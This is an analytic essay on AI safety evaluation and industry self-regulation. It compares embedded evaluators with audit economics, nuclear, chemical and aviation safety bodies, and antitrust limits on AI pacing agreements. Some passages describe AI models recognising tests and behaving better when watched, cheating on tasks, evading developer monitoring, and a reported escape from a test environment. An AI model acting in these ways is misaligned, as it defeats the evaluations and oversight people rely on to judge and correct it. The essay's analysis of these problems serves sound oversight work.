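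Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to bring Claude to large organisations, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it (Anthropic, 2025). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture sells a security product powered by Claude and expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double within a year. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would be criticising a product their colleagues sell.

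On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that organisations providing embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that don't mention it.

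Anthropic has partly answered a related objection, that it pays its own evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it said it was funding Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also talking to METR about taking part with METR's own funding. The arrangement with Accenture isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A second evaluator with no commercial ties could reduce the problem if it saw the same things as Accenture and could publish its disagreements.

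OpenAI chose four evaluators with fewer commercial ties but gave them less access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although such checks were a main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal.

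The rules on publication are more detailed than in most earlier tests. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its report. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

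Evaluators with permission to interview staff will also learn little if the staff think that speaking candidly could get them fired. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account.

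### Why auditors go easy on their clients

The objection to Accenture is an old one in economics. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10 a year from a client it expects to keep for five more years, so the relationship is worth 50. An honest but harsh report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, so it has an expected cost of 20. If the auditor writes a soft report and is exposed, it loses 100 in fines and reputation. The auditor therefore gains by writing a soft report whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent.

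Other business with the client makes this much worse. If the auditor also earns 90 a year from consulting for the same client, the relationship is worth 500 and honesty costs the auditor an expected 200. The auditor would then write a soft report even if exposure were certain. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services. Brundage and colleagues draw a related lesson from Enron about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

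An evaluator that takes no company money is under less pressure but can still have the same incentive as a paid one, because it could lose access to the models it tests. METR, for example, is a charity that takes no fee but needs access to unreleased models to do its work.

Auditors can go easy on a client without lying, by choosing a lenient test, accepting a doubtful explanation or running out of time before reaching the most awkward question.

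### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about the same size. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the regulator and the researchers made several changes together:

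- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

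Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that incentives, rather than a shortage of honest or competent auditors, caused most of the false reports. Plants also responded to the new system, reducing their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

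Each of the three main remedies addresses a part of the example above. With random assignment, a harsh report no longer reduces the auditor's future work, so the auditor doesn't lose 20 by being honest. Central payment stops the client from using the fee as leverage. Back-checks increase the chance of exposure. The researchers introduced all three together, so the experiment supports the combination but can't show how much each remedy contributed.

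AI developers could copy some of this fairly easily. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pay into a common assessment fund. Back-checks might be simpler than in Gujarat, where a chimney's emissions change from day to day. A developer can store an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested, and a second evaluator can repeat a sample of the tests on it.

Random assignment is harder because only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and each specialises. If three of them can test for biological risks, drawing one at random still takes the choice away from the developer, but a random draw is impossible if only one is qualified. Developers would also have to trust every organisation in the pool with their secrets.

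The larger difference is that the law required Gujarat's plants to undergo the audits, and the regulator could penalise or close a plant based on the results. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could leave the scheme. It would be more likely to stay if leaving meant losing something, such as insurance or government contracts, and Brundage and colleagues propose using public procurement in this way.

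### Tests between rivals

Competitors have the expertise and computing power to test one another's models, and they don't depend on one another for fees. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their results in August.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions but made more errors. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. An internal team might have missed some of these weaknesses because it tends to test for the failures it already worries about.

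Brundage and colleagues count the exercise among the field's promising but early developments. It was easier to agree on than a pre-release test would have been because the models were already public. Neither company had to reveal an unreleased product, and a bad result couldn't delay a launch.

Musk has suggested that competitors test one another's models before release. A developer would be tempted to exaggerate a rival's problems, but if the rival will soon test the developer's model, the developer also has a reason to be lenient and hope for the same in return. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how close the race is. Publishing the test questions and the model's answers would help with both problems because others could see whether the verdict was fair, though this isn't possible for tests about weapons.

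### What tests cannot show

An evaluator can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it once. It is much harder to show that a model won't do it. If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With a million similar requests a day, that would allow up to 3,000 failures a day.

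This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, which they often don't. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from these results beyond the test's specific settings. Models that act on their own over long periods, or alongside other models, can go wrong in many more ways than a chatbot.

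Results also go out of date, because a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools after the test without changing the model itself. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that evaluation has to be continuous, since a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Fathom campaigns for licensed bodies that would do such work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Brundage and colleagues also reach it. They want each audit to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when these no longer hold.

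A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it can't recognise any tests, an evaluator who runs 1,000 of them will see about ten failures and is almost certain to see at least one. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, the evaluator will see about one failure on average, and the model has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test. More tests of the same kind help only a little, and not at all if the model recognises every one.

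Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in conditions where they believe they are unobserved. Mallen is less pessimistic about current models. He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when they cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. But some of that evidence comes from tests, and it will become less reliable if models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

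Evaluators inside a company can partly avoid this problem by studying models during ordinary work, when the models are less likely to treat the situation as a test. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. It will rely partly on behaviour flagged by OpenAI's own monitoring systems, and that material excludes anything the systems missed. METR's assignment includes looking for behaviour that monitoring missed, but only within a single training run.

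## Industry-run safety bodies in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but it can't make the developer act. American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and airlines responded to disasters by founding or joining bodies that try to change how companies behave. These bodies have very different rules, and researchers have decades of records on the results. The three cases are only loosely natural experiments, because the industries also differ in their technology, competitors and regulators.

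### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described INPO in detail while looking for a model that offshore drilling companies could copy.

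The utilities shared financial liability as well as a reputation. In a commentary on insurance for AI, Reddy points out that American law made every reactor operator pay towards the damage from a major accident at any plant. He thinks INPO arose partly because operators realised that another company's negligence could cost them money.

In 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 studied the site's data for two weeks, spent two more weeks at the plant, and then took a week or two to write up and review its findings. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that one inspection, so they could take ideas back to their own plants. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which few government agencies can do.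 Its budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded every nuclear site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the sites with a 1 and did not mention the rest.

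In the laboratory games, players had to spend their own money to fine a free-rider, but a chief executive already at the meeting can punish a colleague at almost no expense by asking an awkward question. The executives also had a reason to ask, since they might have to help pay for the colleague's accident.

### The insurer and the regulator

INPO's members could not easily leave. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners run jointly, insures them against damage to their own sites. It reviews INPO's grades at least once a year and charges the best sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and it might lose its cover. No utility had tried to leave by the time of the oil spill commission's report.

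The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can close a plant. INPO keeps its grades from the public but tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a site. In the best-known case, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems from December 1984 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees who slept on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

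Peer pressure had not fixed the Peach Bottom plant before the NRC closed it, although the oil spill commission treats the case as the one that proved INPO's power. INPO's criticism damaged the executives so much partly because the plant could not reopen without the NRC's approval.

Since the 1980s American reactors have become more efficient and have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout and all the utilities belonged to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Jeff Place of INPO told the American Nuclear Society in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and asked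 whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Most American chemical companies stayed out of their industry's safety programme, so participants can be compared with non-participants, which is not possible in nuclear power. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to follow it.

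Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what procedures and staff to have but not how much to reduce their pollution. A company could satisfy a requirement to cut waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the first large study.

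*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which manufacturing plants above a certain size must report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

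Raw totals would be misleading, because some chemicals are much more toxic than others and large plants naturally emit more. King and Lenox therefore compared the companies in three steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in that year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate.
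3. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care if they polluted more than others in their branch of the industry or belonged to a dirtier branch. They were also more likely to be members if they were larger, focused on chemicals, or had a well-known name and therefore a reputation to protect. King and Lenox measured how well known companies were by asking business students which ones they recognised.

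Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but that finding is less certain. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, though that method estimates the effect of membership using only the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

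The industry as a whole reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme helped mainly by putting pressure on companies that had not joined.

A later study of the same industry, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme.

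Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimate that it reduced the chance of a serious accident at members' plants by 69 per cent over the same years. Their explanation is that accident prevention pays for itself more often than pollution control does. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents by attending more closely to safety. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment and earns the company nothing.

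The estimated 69 per cent reduction calls for some caution. Members' plants actually had more accidents than non-members' plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The reduction comes from a statistical model meant to correct for the kind of company that joins. Under that model, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants, and the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. If the estimate is right, a programme without penalties can still work when its members would benefit privately from meeting its requirements.

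### Why weak rules attract poor performers

Political scientists call programmes like Responsible Care "voluntary clubs". A club gives its members a good name that outsiders don't share. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski separate a company's decision whether to join from its later decision whether to follow the rules. If nobody checks, a careless company can get the good name without changing anything.

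Suppose five of ten companies are careful. Outsiders can't tell the club's members apart, so membership is worth 10 to each member if all members are careful and 5 if half are. Joining costs 1. A careful company that stays out can still show its record to anyone who asks, which is worth 5 to it. A careless company that stays out gets nothing.

If all ten join and nobody checks them, each gets 5 − 1 = 4. The careless companies gain from joining, but the careful ones would do better outside. As careful companies leave, membership becomes worth less, which gives more of them a reason to go. This process, called adverse selection, ends with only careless members in the club and a name that is worthless.

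Now suppose inspectors make every careless member spend 7 on real precautions. All members are now careful, so membership is worth 10. A careful company gets 9 by joining and 5 by staying out. A careless company gets 10 − 1 − 7 = 2 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins and becomes safer. If the precautions cost more than 9, it would stay out, but the club would keep its good reputation.

Responsible Care fits only part of this account. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, but King and Lenox found little sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join after 1990. One likely reason is that a company that left would also lose its voice in the trade association. Large companies also wanted the whole industry to look better, so they had a reason to stay even alongside poor performers.

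Strict rules discourage some companies from joining. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension between attracting members and upholding standards. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, tried to satisfy all its members, and industry officials told the oil spill commission that its safety standards had increasingly become ones that nearly every company could already meet. The Institute was also the industry's chief lobbyist and regularly opposed stricter government rules. The commission concluded that a safety body for offshore drilling had to be separate from it. INPO's main job is safety, unlike that of the Chemical Manufacturers Association.

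### Responsible Care with outside certification

Critics had shown early on that Responsible Care's members did not keep even its simpler promises. In 1992 a consumer group called 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and only 17 per cent of those answered all nine, or about one in ten of the plants called. In 1996 the association began having members review one another. Two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information.

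From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required every member to obtain certification from an outside body and renew it every three years. This looks like the remedy that club theory recommends, and researchers could test it by comparing members with non-members before and after the change:

| Study | Plants | Years | Outcome | Average effect of certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
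| Li and colleagues (2018) | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Accidents | None that the researchers could detect |
| *Third-Party Certification* (2019) | 821 | 1996–2010 | Emissions | None that the researchers could detect |

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reported similar results after accounting for companies choosing whether to join. "No detectable effect" doesn't prove that certification did nothing, because serious accidents are rare and a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

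There may also have been little left to gain on accidents. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found no safety advantage for members between 1995 and 2010 and suggest that other companies may have caught up. That explanation is less convincing for pollution, because members had been doing badly on it.

More worryingly, the certifiers may have checked the wrong thing. They certified a company's management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment measured chimney emissions and reported to a regulator that could close the plant. Responsible Care certifiers had no emissions limit to enforce and no regulator to report to.

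Certification has worked better elsewhere. The 2014 draft cites two studies in which plants improved after adopting ISO 14001, an independently audited international standard for environmental management. Companies choose whether to adopt ISO 14001, whereas a chemical company must accept Responsible Care to belong to its trade association. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the kind of company that adopts ISO 14001 rather than from the standard itself.

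The American Chemistry Council reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Telling whether Responsible Care caused the reduction would require figures for similar companies outside the programme. In King and Lenox's data, emissions fell much further even though the programme apparently achieved little.

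### Aviation and near misses

Aviation's voluntary bodies mostly try to learn from mistakes and leave punishment to the regulator. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings.

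A pilot who makes a mistake can send a confidential report to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by a pilot who has used the system, explains that NASA protected his identity and that filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an unintentional violation. By giving up a few penalties, the FAA learns about problems it would otherwise hear of only after a crash.

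Immunity gives pilots a reason to report hazards because they could otherwise lose their licences. If the FAA had no power to punish them, immunity would be less of an incentive. Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards, since they are on board the aircraft.

The second kind of body is a joint safety team. In 1996 two airliners crashed soon after take-off from Miami and New York, killing 340 people in total. A White House commission then called for an 80 per cent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The government, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. Its members study accident and flight data, identify the most common causes of fatal accidents, and agree on changes to training, equipment and procedures. Each member adopts the changes voluntarily, and the team doesn't grade or expel airlines.

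According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins says the risk has been close to zero in recent years and proposes a team like aviation's for AI. But flying had been getting safer for decades before aviation's team existed. The oil spill commission reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to 4 or 5 by 1991, even though flights increased at least tenfold. The FAA also made some of the new safety equipment compulsory, so the voluntary changes cannot explain all of the later improvement.

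Shared data helps only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that records from before the crash contained thousands of close approaches between helicopters and airliners there.

### How AI differs

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can play an important part because companies have the expertise and money to deal with new risks. Its recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and for national regulators.

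Simpson and colleagues chose industries in which industry groups had helped to improve safety. Their selection makes sense for studying how such groups work, but it can't show how often they succeed. Adding chemicals makes the record look less encouraging, and adding banking makes it look worse still. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let America's largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

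Frontier AI differs from each of the three industries in ways that affect what its companies could copy:

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Airlines | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between companies | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Technology | Fairly uniform | Varied | Fairly uniform | Secret and changing quickly |
| Outsiders' view of failures | Regulator inspects plants | Public emissions data | Crashes are obvious | Often depends on the developer |
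| Strongest penalty | Regulator closes the plant | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Regulator grounds the airline | None that covers all developers |

When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state regulators controlled, so a utility could lend an engineer to a struggling neighbour without losing customers. Airlines cooperate on safety even though they compete with one another, but an airline can tell its rivals about a confusing approach to an airport without revealing how it makes money. In AI, safety information is harder to separate from commercial information. Anthropic removed details from METR's autumn review partly because they could have shown other companies how to develop AI faster.

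Competition between AI developers makes INPO's use of peer inspectors difficult to copy. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would be well qualified to judge its safeguards, but would also learn things useful to OpenAI. The drilling industry raised the same worry with the oil spill commission. AI developers could use independent inspectors instead, though they would lose some of the expertise and exchange of ideas that made INPO useful to its members.

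King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made companies report their emissions. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable database that covers both members and non-members of a voluntary body. The public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in July 2026 because OpenAI disclosed it. A voluntary AI body could therefore fail as Responsible Care did without any researcher being able to show it.

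Developers could start by agreeing in advance which events they would report. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes this proposal to Ortega, one of the three who studied aviation and nuclear power. A confidential system modelled on NASA's could also take reports from individual employees, who may notice problems that their company doesn't want to disclose. It would need to protect them from their employers, because a regulator's promise of immunity would not stop a company from firing them.

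King and Lenox think one reason INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not is that the NRC could punish a utility that ignored INPO. They suggest that a voluntary scheme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge the members and have no stake in the result. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later similarly concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

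American AI developers can refuse even a government review of a new model before its release. If they copied INPO's private grades, a chief executive whose company got a poor grade of 4 might feel embarrassed in front of competitors, but nobody could close the company's data centres. Secrecy would also be harder to defend. INPO can keep its grades private because the NRC inspects the same plants and hears about serious problems. Without such a regulator, an AI body would probably have to publish its grades to put any pressure on its members, who might then be less candid with its inspectors.

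Even a strong regulator would find AI harder to inspect than a reactor. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that AI's capabilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. INPO's inspectors can return after two years and find much the same reactor, whereas an AI developer may have replaced its main model several times in that period.

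AI developers have one advantage in coordinating, because even a broad count of frontier developers is smaller than INPO's 26 utilities. They could also copy INPO's link to insurance without waiting for a law. Suppose five developers agreed that each would pay up to $2 billion if any of them caused a catastrophe. A developer that thought a rival had a 1 per cent chance of causing one in the next year would face an expected bill of up to $20 million for that rival alone, so it would have a reason to help pay for inspections. But if the inspectors found that the rival was dangerous, the developer would also have a reason to leave the pool, which American reactor operators can't do because the law makes them pay.

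## Industry bodies in AI and competition law

AI already has an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, though it is much weaker than INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, five days after making their first commitments at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Forum is a nonprofit funded by its member companies. It publishes guidance on how to test for dangerous capabilities, when to apply stronger safeguards and how to work with outside evaluators. In 2023 the Forum and several philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. INPO, by comparison, had an annual budget of $99 million.

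In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to misuse them and new capabilities that could be dangerous. A company outside the Forum can read its published guidance but doesn't receive this information, so members have some reason to stay.

The Forum doesn't verify that its members are careful. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It can't inspect or fine its members or delay their next models, and a member that disagrees can leave. In April 2026 Thomas counted xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum. He seems to have counted only American companies, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers don't belong either.

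### The planned Standards Authority

In 2026 three of the Forum's founders began work on a second body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks had started before Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days after the essay. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

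*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives the fullest public account of what happened next, citing unnamed sources. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

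The new body would be the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Its planners want it to:

- support testing by outsiders before a model's release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the pledges they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

These tasks match several weaknesses in existing arrangements. Shared rules on incidents, for example, could begin to provide the kind of data that King and Lenox used to judge Responsible Care. But SAFA will probably come too late to accredit the first auditors under the White House Accord, because companies have to hire them by the end of December.

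The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing centre. They had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and possible scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who runs METR. They had not yet contacted some of these people. Barnes knows the work well, but METR would presumably want accreditation from the body she would be advising.

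Meta and many developers of open-weight models would not be part of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could cover them once their models became capable enough. SAFA's three founders may find it easier to agree on demanding rules than the Forum's six members, but they would also bear the costs while Meta and xAI, two of their closest American competitors, stayed outside. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public concern.

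The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been confirmed by the first week of December.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

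*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains why a joint slowdown might fall into the first group. If several developers agree to train smaller models or release them later, they restrict output, and customers get less than competition would have given them. Good intentions are unlikely to make an agreement lawful if a court classifies it this way. A promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk.

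Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that courts applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition, and that companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's case for pacing resembles the engineers' argument because it rests partly on the claim that competition makes AI development too fast to be safe.

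Sharing information about threats carries less risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyberattacks, provided they kept away from subjects such as prices, output and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same distinction to AI:

| What competitors share or agree on | Legal risk | Example |
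|---|---|---|
| Attacks, flaws in models, misuse, defensive methods | Usually low | Most of the Forum's information-sharing agreement |
| Technical standards and conditions for deployment | Depends on the details | SAFA |
| Release dates, spending on training, pace of development | High | A joint limit on the rate of progress |

People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can claim three times their loss, and any one of the companies that made it may have to pay the whole amount. If a slowdown made AI subscriptions worth $2 a month less to 50 million customers for a year, they would lose $1.2 billion and could claim $3.6 billion.

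Only members of the agreement face this risk. In the Amsterdam game with a return of 0.4, each member of a three-player institution gains 3.3 tokens, so expected legal costs of 4 tokens per member would make it not worth founding. A four-player institution would still be worth founding, because each member gains 11.5 tokens. In practice, though, a slowdown agreement is harder to defend in law when it covers every developer, because customers have no competitor to turn to. That same wide coverage makes the slowdown more effective for safety.

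### The request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, said the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind required no waiver.

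The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Bloomberg, as relayed by Asianet Newsable, reported that the talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down. OpenAI may well be right about those talks, and Amodei may well be right that a joint limit on progress would need the government's help. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, some AI companies had gone well beyond seeking a narrow waiver and had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

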